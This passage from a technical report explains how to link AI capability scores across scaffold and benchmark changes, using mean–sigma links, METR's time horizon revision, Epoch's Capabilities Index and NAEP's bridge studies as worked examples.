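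*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used models as anchors to estimate the difficulty of thousands of benchmark questions, too many to analyze at once. It divided the questions into sets of at least 100, analyzed each set separately, and put the results on one scale using the models, which had all answered every question. The study used more than 3,000 models, and no scaffold changed between the sets. A maintainer usually has far fewer models, and each may respond differently to the new scaffold.

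### Finding tasks that respond differently

Exam boards check their anchors for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is easier for one group than for another of the same ability. For a scaffold change, the maintainer compares the same models on both scaffolds and looks for tasks whose difficulty changed more or less than average.

Let $\ell_{iA}$ be the log-odds that the shared models pass task *i* on scaffold A, which is $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a pass rate *p*. With *n* tasks, the shift specific to task *i* is

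$$\text{DIF}_i=(\ell_{iB}-\ell_{iA})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\ell_{jB}-\ell_{jA})$$

Suppose the average task gains 0.44 on this scale, equivalent to a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 40%. One task goes from 30% to 80%, a gain of 2.23, so its specific shift is 1.79. The new scaffold may have a web browser that this task needs. (A pass rate of 0 or 100% has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually add half a pass and half a fail to each count.)

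Repeated runs provide less evidence about such shifts than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were all passes or all fails in 83% of cases. A statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60%. The maintainer should therefore average each AI model's runs on a task and use the differences between AI models to estimate the noise.

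METR did something similar when it tested the gap between Vivaria and Inspect on each task across five models. Only three of the 170 tasks showed a significant gap, and chance alone could produce several. But with five models, the test could detect only large shifts. METR tested whether each gap was zero, whereas a check for differential functioning first subtracts the average gap. Without that subtraction, the test could flag every task when a scaffold makes them all equally easier.

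After finding suspect tasks, the maintainer needs to re-estimate the link without them. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) automates this for question banks that change over time. The procedure fits a provisional link, removes the tenth of anchors farthest from it, and refits, up to five times. A rule like this removes anchors even when nothing is wrong with them, so a maintainer with only about a hundred tasks would do better to set a fixed limit on distance from the link and read the transcripts of tasks that exceed it.

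A task can be a bad anchor and still belong in the benchmark. If the browser lets models complete it, their higher scores are a real effect of the new scaffold. But when a whole category of tasks shifts together, dropping those tasks as anchors doesn't solve the problem, because the new version weights the models' skills differently.

### Linear and mean–sigma links

A linear link matches the average and spread of the two sets of scores. For models scored on both versions, with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s_x$ on the old version and $\bar{y}$ and $s_y$ on the new one, it converts an old score *x* to

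$$y=\bar{y}+\frac{s_y}{s_x}(x-\bar{x})=kx+c$$

The slope *k* is $s_y/s_x$, and the intercept *c* is $\bar{y}-k\bar{x}$. A model one standard deviation above average on the old version stays one standard deviation above average after conversion.

Ordinary regression also gives a straight line, but its slope is *k* times the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.9, using regression to convert a score to the new version and back shrinks its distance from the average by 19%. Regression gives the best prediction of a missing score, but testers don't use it for equating because it fails the symmetry condition.

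A linear link through two models always fits them perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the link is right. In the invented example, the old scores of 40 and 45 became 42 and 60, so the slope is 18/5, or 3.6. The link would convert an old score of 30 to 6 and an old score of 50 to 78.

The mean–sigma method applies the same arithmetic to estimates from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. A common version gives the chance of success as

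$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* controls how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Replacing *θ* with $k\theta+c$, *b* with $kb+c$ and *a* with $a/k$ leaves every probability unchanged, so separate analyses of two versions can give different numbers for the same abilities. The mean–sigma method finds *k* and *c* by matching the mean and standard deviation of the shared questions' difficulties, or of the shared test-takers' abilities.

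METR's time horizon formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human completion time as difficulty. Human times don't depend on the scaffold, so matching them would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 regardless of the scaffold's effect. The quantities to match are therefore the shared models' log horizons instead.

If log horizons grow steadily at a rate *g* per day, the old series is $\log h=r+gt$, where *r* is its starting level and *t* is the date. After the link, it becomes

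$$\log h'=(kr+c)+(kg)t$$

The intercept *c* raises or lowers the whole line without changing its growth rate. The slope *k* multiplies the growth rate and divides the doubling time. A link factor is the special case in which *k* is 1.

### Matching curves and distributions

Mean–sigma can give too much influence to a few badly estimated difficulties. If almost no model passes a task, for example, the data show that it is hard but not how hard. The Stocking–Lord method instead compares the total score that each version's estimates predict on the shared tasks. It chooses *k* and *c* to minimize

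$$F(k,c)=\sum_q w_q\Big[\sum_i p(\theta_q;a_i',b_i')-\sum_i p\big(\theta_q;\tfrac{a_i}{k},\,kb_i+c\big)\Big]^2$$

The unprimed estimates come from the old version and the primed ones from the new version. The outer sum covers a range of ability levels $\theta_q$, weighted by $w_q$. A related method by Haebara compares the curves task by task, so errors on different tasks can't cancel.

More elaborate methods don't always perform better. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) compared four methods for converting between two clinical scales of Machado–Joseph disease, an inherited neurological disorder. It used each method to predict patients' scores on one scale from their scores on the other. Mean–sigma and Stocking–Lord had the smallest errors, which were nearly equal, and Haebara's method had the largest.

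Stocking–Lord is hard to use for a capability series because it needs reliable estimates of every shared task's difficulty on each scaffold, and a dozen models can't provide them. It also relies on shared tasks, so it can't separate a better model from a scaffold that makes all tasks easier. A maintainer with enough data for Stocking–Lord could fit all the versions together instead of linking separate analyses.

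Equipercentile linking drops the assumption of a straight line. It converts an old score to the new score with the same percentile rank:

$$e(x)=G^{-1}[F(x)]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of test-takers who score at or below $x$ on the old version, and $G$ is the equivalent for the new one. This method can correct for a scaffold that helps mid-range models most, but it needs enough models to estimate both distributions, and Moses notes that it requires more data than a linear link. Seven models would provide only seven points, and conversions between those points would be guesses. There is also no percentile to match beyond the strongest shared model, so the method can't convert scores in the range where new models appear.

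### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR's January 2026 release is a real example, although it changed both the tasks and the platform. Its table gives horizons for seven models in both versions. The last column shows the result of a mean–sigma link fitted to the logarithms of all seven models' horizons.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change | 1.0 converted by the link (minutes) |
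|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 96 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 107 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 446 |

In natural logarithms, the old horizons have a mean of 3.92 and a standard deviation of 1.467, and the new ones have a mean of 3.88 and a standard deviation of 1.864. The slope is 1.864/1.467, or 1.27, and the intercept is −1.10. The link is therefore

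$$h'=0.33\,h^{1.27}$$

It lengthens horizons above about 58 minutes and shortens those below. Dividing the old version's doubling time of 165 days by 1.27 gives 130 days, close to the 131 days METR found with the new version.

An overlap splice would have missed this change. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, close to 1, because the falls for GPT-4 nearly cancel the rises for later models. Multiplying every old horizon by 0.96 would have left the doubling time at 165 days.

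The link is less precise than its near-perfect match with METR's 131 days suggests. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 446 minutes, 40% above its measured horizon, and places GPT-5 18% below its measured horizon. METR also fitted its two trends to slightly different sets of models, so such a close match is partly luck.

The slope depends mostly on the two GPT-4 versions. They account for about two-thirds of the squared spread in both columns, and without them the slope falls to 1.06, which would reduce the doubling time only to 156 days. The horizons of the other five models are too similar to show whether the true slope is close to 1. A regression on those five alone has a 95% interval for the slope from about 0.6 to 1.5.

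The high correlation between the versions isn't enough to justify linking their scores either. Moses cites a recommendation to align two tests' scales only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more, the level at which regression on one score halves the uncertainty about the other. The seven pairs of log horizons correlate at 0.99, but the models' horizons range from 5 minutes to almost 5 hours, so almost any two measures of software skill would put the models in roughly the same order.

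The GPT-4 versions are also weak anchors because of where they fall on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. All four GPT-4 horizons in the table lie between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes, where a small change in performance can produce a large change in the horizon. The falls of 35% and 57% may therefore exaggerate how differently GPT-4 performed on the two versions. Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals.

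### How much of the slope came from the platform

The slope of 1.27 combines the effects of new tasks and a new platform. In the table, the row for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reflects only the new tasks. Both of its horizons come from Vivaria, so the change of platform can't explain the 35% fall between them.

METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 with both task suites on both platforms, so one can calculate separate mean–sigma slopes for the change of task suite and the change of platform.

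| Change | Held constant | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks to new | Vivaria | 1.26 |
| Old tasks to new | Inspect | 1.18 |
| Vivaria to Inspect | Old tasks | 1.15 |
| Vivaria to Inspect | New tasks | 1.07 |

Making both changes gives 1.36 in either order, apart from rounding. Averaged over the two orders, the tasks account for about two-thirds of this on a logarithmic scale and the platform for one-third. This agrees with METR's view that the platform mattered less, though its share isn't negligible.

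These slopes depend heavily on GPT-4o, the only weak model of the three. The rounding of its horizons on the new tasks is enough to put the last slope anywhere from 1.01 to 1.15. The larger comparison on the old tasks also depends heavily on GPT-4o, since the slope for the change of platform is 1.14 with all five models but 1.01 without it. The data are compatible with a platform that helped newer models more, and also with one that only suited GPT-4o badly.

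### Why an August audit found a smaller slope

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data behind AI forecasts as of August 12, 2026. Costa linked the same two versions using seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Costa concluded that a simple shift on the logarithmic scale doesn't describe the change well.

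Part of the difference from 1.27 comes from the method. Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old horizons as free of error and gives a lower slope than mean–sigma. The effect is small because the correlation is 0.99, and regression on METR's January figures still gives 1.26.

The rest probably comes from a correction to the data. According to its update log, METR fixed the penalty in its curve-fitting on March 3, between the January table and the audit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty had exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models. If METR corrected the new version and left the old one as first published, the new horizons moved closer together and the slope fell. The changes could have been well below the 20% maximum METR reported, since raising both GPT-4 horizons in the new version by 10% and lowering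 those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10% reduces the regression slope from 1.26 to 1.21.

The two estimates are statistically compatible, since each lies inside the other's interval. Regression on the January figures gives an interval from 1.08 to 1.45, as wide as Costa's.

Costa tested the result by leaving out one model at a time, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This test may overstate how stable the link is. If the audit used the same seven models, removing one version of GPT-4 leaves the other, which keeps the slope high. With both removed, regression on the January figures gives a slope of 1.03. A maintainer whose overlap contains a small cluster of old models should test the slope without the whole cluster, as well as without each model in turn.

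### What the choice of link does to a forecast

The links imply quite different growth rates for the same history. The table applies each link to the old doubling time of 165 days.

| Link from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | Slope | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap splice with a factor of 0.96 | 1 | 165 days |
| Mean–sigma without the GPT-4 versions | 1.06 | 156 days |
| Costa's regression | 1.21 | 137 days |
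| Mean–sigma with all seven models | 1.27 | 130 days |

An error in the level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If every horizon is 10% too long, a forecast based on a 165-day doubling time reaches any given horizon about 23 days too early. The effect of an error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have to double about five times to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That takes about 820 days at a doubling time of 165 days and 646 at 130, a difference of almost six months.

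## Fitting every scaffold version on one scale

Splices and equating links join two versions of a series at a time. A maintainer with several scaffolds and benchmarks, and results for only some combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, can instead use what testing bodies call concurrent calibration. This method treats each benchmark under each scaffold version as a separate test, and estimates the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model in a single statistical fit. Models don't need results on every test, as long as enough of them have results on more than one.

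### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because models score near 100% on most benchmarks within months or a few years. A single benchmark can't separate two models that are both too weak to score above zero or both strong enough to get everything right. Putting many benchmarks of varying difficulty on one scale covers the whole range. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

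The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m-D_b]\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and one at 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

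The fit uses only the scores, not release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues still found that the leading models improved roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On that scale, a scaffold that made every benchmark 0.05 units easier would have the same effect as about a month of progress.

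### Giving each scaffold its own difficulty

Epoch's formula has no term for the scaffold. A maintainer can add one by giving the difficulty and slope a second subscript, *a*:

$$\text{score}(m,b,a)=\sigma\big(\alpha_{ba}[C_m-D_{ba}]\big)$$

If scaffold B makes a benchmark easier for every model, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is lower under B than under A, and the gap between the two difficulties links the results from the two scaffolds. In an example with three invented models, one benchmark has a slope of 0.1 under both scaffolds. The maintainer fixes the scale by setting the capability of the model that ran on both scaffolds to 140.

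| Invented scores | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | not run | 131.5 |
| Bridge model | 50% | 60% | 140 (fixed) |
| New model | not run | 75% | 146.9 |

The bridge model scored 50% on A, so the benchmark's difficulty under A is 140. The log-odds of its 60% on B are 0.405. Dividing by the slope gives 4.1 points, so the difficulty under B is 135.9. The old model's 30% puts it 8.5 points below the difficulty under A, and the new model's 75% puts it 11.0 points above the difficulty under B. The two models are therefore 15.4 points apart, although they were never run on the same scaffold. A maintainer who ignored the change of scaffold would have placed the new model at 151.0, which is 4.1 points too high.

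So far, concurrent calibration amounts to a splice on a different scale, but it does more when the record includes other benchmarks. Suppose the bridge model's developer had withdrawn it before scaffold B existed, but the old and new models had both taken a multiple-choice science test that needs no tools. If that test put them at 131.5 and 146.9, the old model's score on scaffold A would give the difficulty under A, and the new model's score on scaffold B would give the difficulty under B. The fit would recover the 4.1 points without any model having run on both scaffolds. This would help a maintainer whose old models or software no longer work.

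The indirect route assumes that one number describes a model's capability on every task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but adopted the assumption for simplicity. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

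Errors of this kind can be mistaken for scaffold effects. Suppose the new model is as good at agentic tasks as the table implies, but its science score places it at only 142.9. To match the 75% on scaffold B, the fit would have to make B easier than it is, which would raise the estimated scaffold effect from 4.1 points to 8.1. About half of those 8.1 points would be real progress in agentic work. If developers have been improving their models' agentic skills faster than their science knowledge, every indirect link is biased in the same direction.

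A fit with several kinds of capability could remove the bias, but it is harder to estimate. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs converged on a different solution from the rest, which moved the projected dates for passing human experts by a few months to years. A maintainer should therefore use indirect links to supplement models that ran on both scaffolds, and check whether the two kinds of link agree.

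### When few models connect the versions

Like any IRT scale, the ECI has no natural zero or unit, so a convention has to set both. But if no model has scores on both scaffold A and scaffold B, the zero and unit can be set independently for each group of scores, and no data relate the two groups.

The software may return an answer even when a group is disconnected from the rest. Ho and colleagues' fit included a small penalty on large parameter values, and such a penalty gives a disconnected group a definite position that isn't based on any score. A Bayesian fit would at least give a very wide interval. Before fitting, the maintainer should check that shared models connect every version to the others. One shared model fixes the shift only if the slope is already known, as the worked example assumed. If the slope is unknown, the maintainer needs two shared models well apart in capability,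 and a third to check whether the link fits.

If only one or two models connect two scaffolds, errors in their scores carry over to the other models' estimates. In the worked example, the bridge model scored 60% on scaffold B. With 50 tasks, it could easily have scored 53% by bad luck. The estimated difficulty under B would then be 138.8, and every model that had run only on B would gain 2.9 points. Running the new models more times wouldn't help, because the error is in the bridge model's score.

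Bridge models also need scores in the middle of the range. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely one score locates a model on the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest private tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, gives an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The calculation uses a deliberately simple model, but scores near 100% are generally less informative because large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score there. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

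Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has a weak connection of this kind. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the external ones, so Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same formula and many of the same models. The link is weak despite the large data set because its strength depends on how many scores connect the two groups.

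The weakness matters because evaluators have drawn conclusions about the pace of progress from Anthropic's scale, the AECI. METR estimated that progress on it had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. An acceleration is a change of slope, so measuring one requires the right stretch of the scale as well as the right level, and a sparse connection leaves the stretch less certain. Outsiders can't easily refit the scale to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

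Connections also weaken when a maintainer reruns only the models that readers care about. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR left out some older models because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to affect the trend. Such models are still useful in a joint fit. A mediocre model that is still available and scores 40% on both scaffolds connects them better than a famous one that scores 98%.

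### How Epoch handles scaffolds

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and collects the other scores from outside sources. Ho and colleagues state that the outside results generally use different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. The formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, whatever the scaffold, so any effect of the scaffold ends up in the noise or in the model's estimated capability. Epoch AI lists better infrastructure for like-for-like comparison as future work.

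Averaging over dozens of benchmarks reduces the error from scaffold effects if those effects are unrelated to each other. It doesn't correct for a steady improvement in everyone's scaffolds, which appears in the index as progress in models. The ECI is therefore closer to a measure of models combined with the scaffolds of their time than to a measure of models alone.

Splitting every benchmark by scaffold would separate out the scaffold's effect but leave fewer scores for each version. The 2025 fit had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, an average of 35 scores per benchmark. With two scaffold versions of each benchmark, the average would fall to about 17. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions were better on benchmarks with more scores. The predictions explained 71% of the variation on average where there were more than 25 scores, and 81% where there were more than 40. It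 makes sense to split only the agentic benchmarks, and to give both versions the same slope unless the models scored on both show a clear difference.

### Two reference models and a Bayesian revision

The 2025 paper fixed the shift and the stretch by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. For the public index, Epoch AI instead rescales the results after each fit so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The "rough plan", according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is to keep these values as benchmarks are added.

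The two reference models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The reference models should have many scores on both old and new scaffolds, because any error in their estimated positions moves or stretches the whole scale.

In 2026 Epoch replaced the original fitting method, least squares, which Ho and colleagues had used to find the single set of values that best fit the scores. They had drawn error bars by checking how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse. The new method is Bayesian. It starts from broad assumptions about each quantity and uses the scores to narrow them to a range of plausible values. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, and the assumed noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The index reports the mean for each model with a 90% interval.

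*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change, better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The fit produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values, so one can count how often one model ranks above another. In a fit with scaffold subscripts, the same sets would give an interval for the gap between a benchmark's difficulties under scaffolds A and B. That interval is the uncertainty of the link, and it would carry through automatically to every comparison across the switch.

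Since the revision, Epoch AI has also moved scores of exactly 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, because the noise model can't handle them. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on the 99.9% limit. They might, because under the formula, an expected score of 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI requires a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while 99% requires only 22. A series whose newest models get perfect scores on an old scaffold should drop those results or add harder tasks, so that the models' estimated lead doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit.

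The objection that capability measures lack units of constant size applies here too. A joint fit can put two scaffolds on the same scale, but the scale's units still come from the chosen curve. Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a shared measurement artifact.

### Rebuilding a scale from its components

Economists who study the AI market need a measure of model quality that stays consistent for years, and two recent papers built their own. One of them, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), measured how quickly AI models lose revenue to newer rivals. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organization, already publishes a composite index of model quality, but it rescales the index whenever it revises the benchmarks, so a score of 50 represents a different level of quality before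 and after a revision.

The economists fitted one capability value to each model version, using individual benchmark scores recovered from monthly archived copies of the leaderboard. They set GPT-4o of May 2024 to zero and used one standard deviation across the models on sale as the unit. These estimates covered 88% of the model versions. For some purposes, such as deciding which models were leading at release, the economists used a chain-linked version of the published index because it covered every version. A maintainer faces the same trade-off, because concurrent calibration requires the component results, while a chain can use headline scores if enough models have them from both before and after each revision.

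The paper's solution works only because someone preserved the components. For a capability series, this means storing every run with the scaffold version that produced it, because a composite score that mixes results from two scaffolds can't be separated by scaffold later.

Zhu, whose price index for AI services depends on a similar scale, was more worried about new benchmarks distorting old results. He used fixed-parameter equating, which first fits only ten anchor benchmarks that connect older and newer models. It then holds the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. Each anchor needed at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points among the newer models' scores.

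Holding the anchors fixed keeps a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in the anchors then affects everything else on it. Zhu tested whether each anchor was equally hard for older and newer models of the same capability. His main test could not assess seven of the ten anchors because they came out before nearly every model in the data. A second test covered nine anchors and flagged six. The pattern is consistent with newer models having seen the questions in training.

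Better scaffolds or prompts for newer models could produce the same pattern. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors but only 19% of those on other benchmarks, and developers can choose their own set-ups. The test can't separate these causes, but it shows that keeping a benchmark's questions fixed isn't enough to make it a stable anchor.

Removing these six anchors barely changed Zhu's ranking of models but could sharply reduce his estimated fall in prices. A maintainer who checks only that two fits rank the models similarly could also miss a large change in the doubling time.

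The noise in Zhu's fit has a standard deviation of 0.449 on the log-odds scale, so a model with an expected score of 50% would often score anywhere from 39% to 61%. A scaffold effect that adds 5 points to one model's score would be hard to distinguish from this noise. Detecting an effect of that size requires many results under each scaffold, or results from the same models under both.

### An uneven time horizon scale

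METR's time horizon avoids reference models by tying difficulty to the time people need for a task. It has its own conversion problem, however, because it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, *f*, estimated from the results of all 26 models:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=A_m-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

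Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, $A_m$ is the model's ability, and *β* is a slope that all models share. The curve is a spline, a smooth line made of joined pieces, constrained never to fall as tasks get longer. A second version estimates a separate difficulty for every task. It also allows for related tasks being unusually hard or easy together, and for repeated runs agreeing more than independent runs would. On held-out data, these statistical models predicted successes better overall than METR's straight line.

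The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This changes what it means for a scaffold to help every model equally. Suppose scaffold B adds the same amount, *δ*, to every model's ability. At the 50% horizon, the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, so the new horizon *h′* satisfies

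$$f(\log_2 h')=f(\log_2 h)+\frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

If *f* is a straight line, every horizon grows by the same factor, so a single link factor is correct. If *f* is flatter in one region, a horizon there must grow by a larger factor to gain the same amount of difficulty. Suppose the scaffold lengthens one model's two-hour horizon by 30%, and *f* is a fifth as steep in the flat region, where another model has a 5-minute horizon. That 5-minute horizon would grow by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, to more than 18 minutes. The scaffold would help both models equally but give link factors of 1.3 and 3.7.

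A maintainer who saw those two factors might conclude that the scaffold favored weak models, and a constant factor set between the two would be wrong for both. The maintainer can avoid both problems by estimating the link on the ability scale, where a single number may be enough, and then converting to minutes. Without that conversion, a constant factor is reasonable only for models whose horizons lie well above the flat region both before and after the switch, which is true of the leading models of 2026 but not of GPT-4.

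Tying the scale to human times also makes its level depend on how accurately METR measured those times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If errors in human times affect all tasks similarly, they shift the trend line but don't change its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

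Joining more data doesn't settle the shape of the trend either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with a Bayesian IRT model and, in an appendix, joins versions 1.0 and 1.1 to include all of METR's models. Four shapes of growth fit the data equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, but between July 2028 and March 2032 if the curve bends upward. For a forecast that far ahead, the choice of shape can matter more than the link between two scaffolds.

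### Interactions and moving histories

A joint fit uses more of the record than a splice, but it can't supply comparisons that nobody made. Add a model–scaffold interaction to the formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b,a)=\sigma\big(\alpha_{ba}[C_m+I_{ma}-D_{ba}]\big)$$

For a model that has run only on scaffold B, $C_m$ and $I_{mB}$ appear only as a sum. In the worked example, the new model's 146.9 could mean a capability of 146.9 with no interaction, or a capability of 143 in a model that suits B unusually well. Both predict the same score. Results from benchmarks without a scaffold would help only if the maintainer trusts the single-number assumption. Otherwise the maintainer has to run the model on A, or accept that its score describes the model on B.

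Separate slopes for each scaffold can account for one kind of interaction, in which a scaffold helps more capable models more. In the report's running example, model X scored 40 on A and 42 on B, and model Y scored 45 and 60. If X has a capability of 140 and Y one of 145, slopes of 0.041 for A and 0.146 for B reproduce all four scores exactly. Capabilities of 140 and 150 with both slopes halved do the same, so the fit doesn't determine how far apart X and Y are. In both cases, B's slope is about 3.6 times A's, meaning that B separates models that much more sharply under this fit. If the slopes are forced to be equal, the fit misses each score by about 3 points. Only testing more models on both scaffolds can show whether B is steeper in general or just suits Y.

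Joint fits can also change the scores of older models, because every new result can change the estimated difficulty of a test, and with it the estimated capability of every model that took the test. Rescaling to reference models doesn't prevent this. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the ECI with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Suppose that on the fit's internal scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and Fable at 4.4. If rerunning GPT-5 on a better scaffold raised its estimate to 2.2, the rescaling would still put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable would fall to 170, and a model at 140 would fall to 139.1, although nobody had rerun either of them.

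Changes to the statistics have the same effect, as when METR removed the penalty from its curve-fitting. A maintainer can use Zhu's approach to keep old scores unchanged, holding constant the old models' capabilities and the difficulties under the old scaffold and estimating only the new values. Any errors in the old estimates then stay in the series. A full refit corrects them but changes past scores with each release.

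## Planning the bridge study

Every linking method works best when several models have run on both scaffolds. A bridge study creates this overlap deliberately by running both versions of a measurement side by side. Testing agencies learned to plan bridge studies after a failure in the 1980s, and later used them to move large exams from paper to computers.

### NAEP's reading anomaly

In 1986, NAEP's reading scores fell so steeply that its staff didn't believe them. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported a substantial drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), staff asked test publishers and state officials whether other reading tests had shown a similar fall, and none had. The staff also considered whether the Challenger space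 shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students.

A panel of 15 experts found that NAEP had changed several things between 1984 and 1986, according to Rothman's *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (1988). The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and included more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes to the test might have hurt weak readers most. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist and the panel's dissenting member, thought the decline in reading was real and suggested that younger children were reading worse because schools taught less phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

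Beaton and colleagues couldn't settle the argument with the existing data. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate the effect of the design changes because nobody had taken the old version in 1986.

In 1988, NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students. Since both samples came from the same year's students, a gap between them would reflect differences between the tests. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analyzed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. As Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that most of the 1986 drop in scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They estimated that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988. But they didn't fully understand the results,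 and NAEP again left 1986 out of its trend.

The questions had stayed the same, as tasks do when a maintainer changes the scaffold. NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of its technical documentation, warns that changes in context and time pressure can add errors that are unacceptably large when the true change is small. After the anomaly, NAEP's contract required extensive field tests of any new design before use.

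### NAEP's move to tablets

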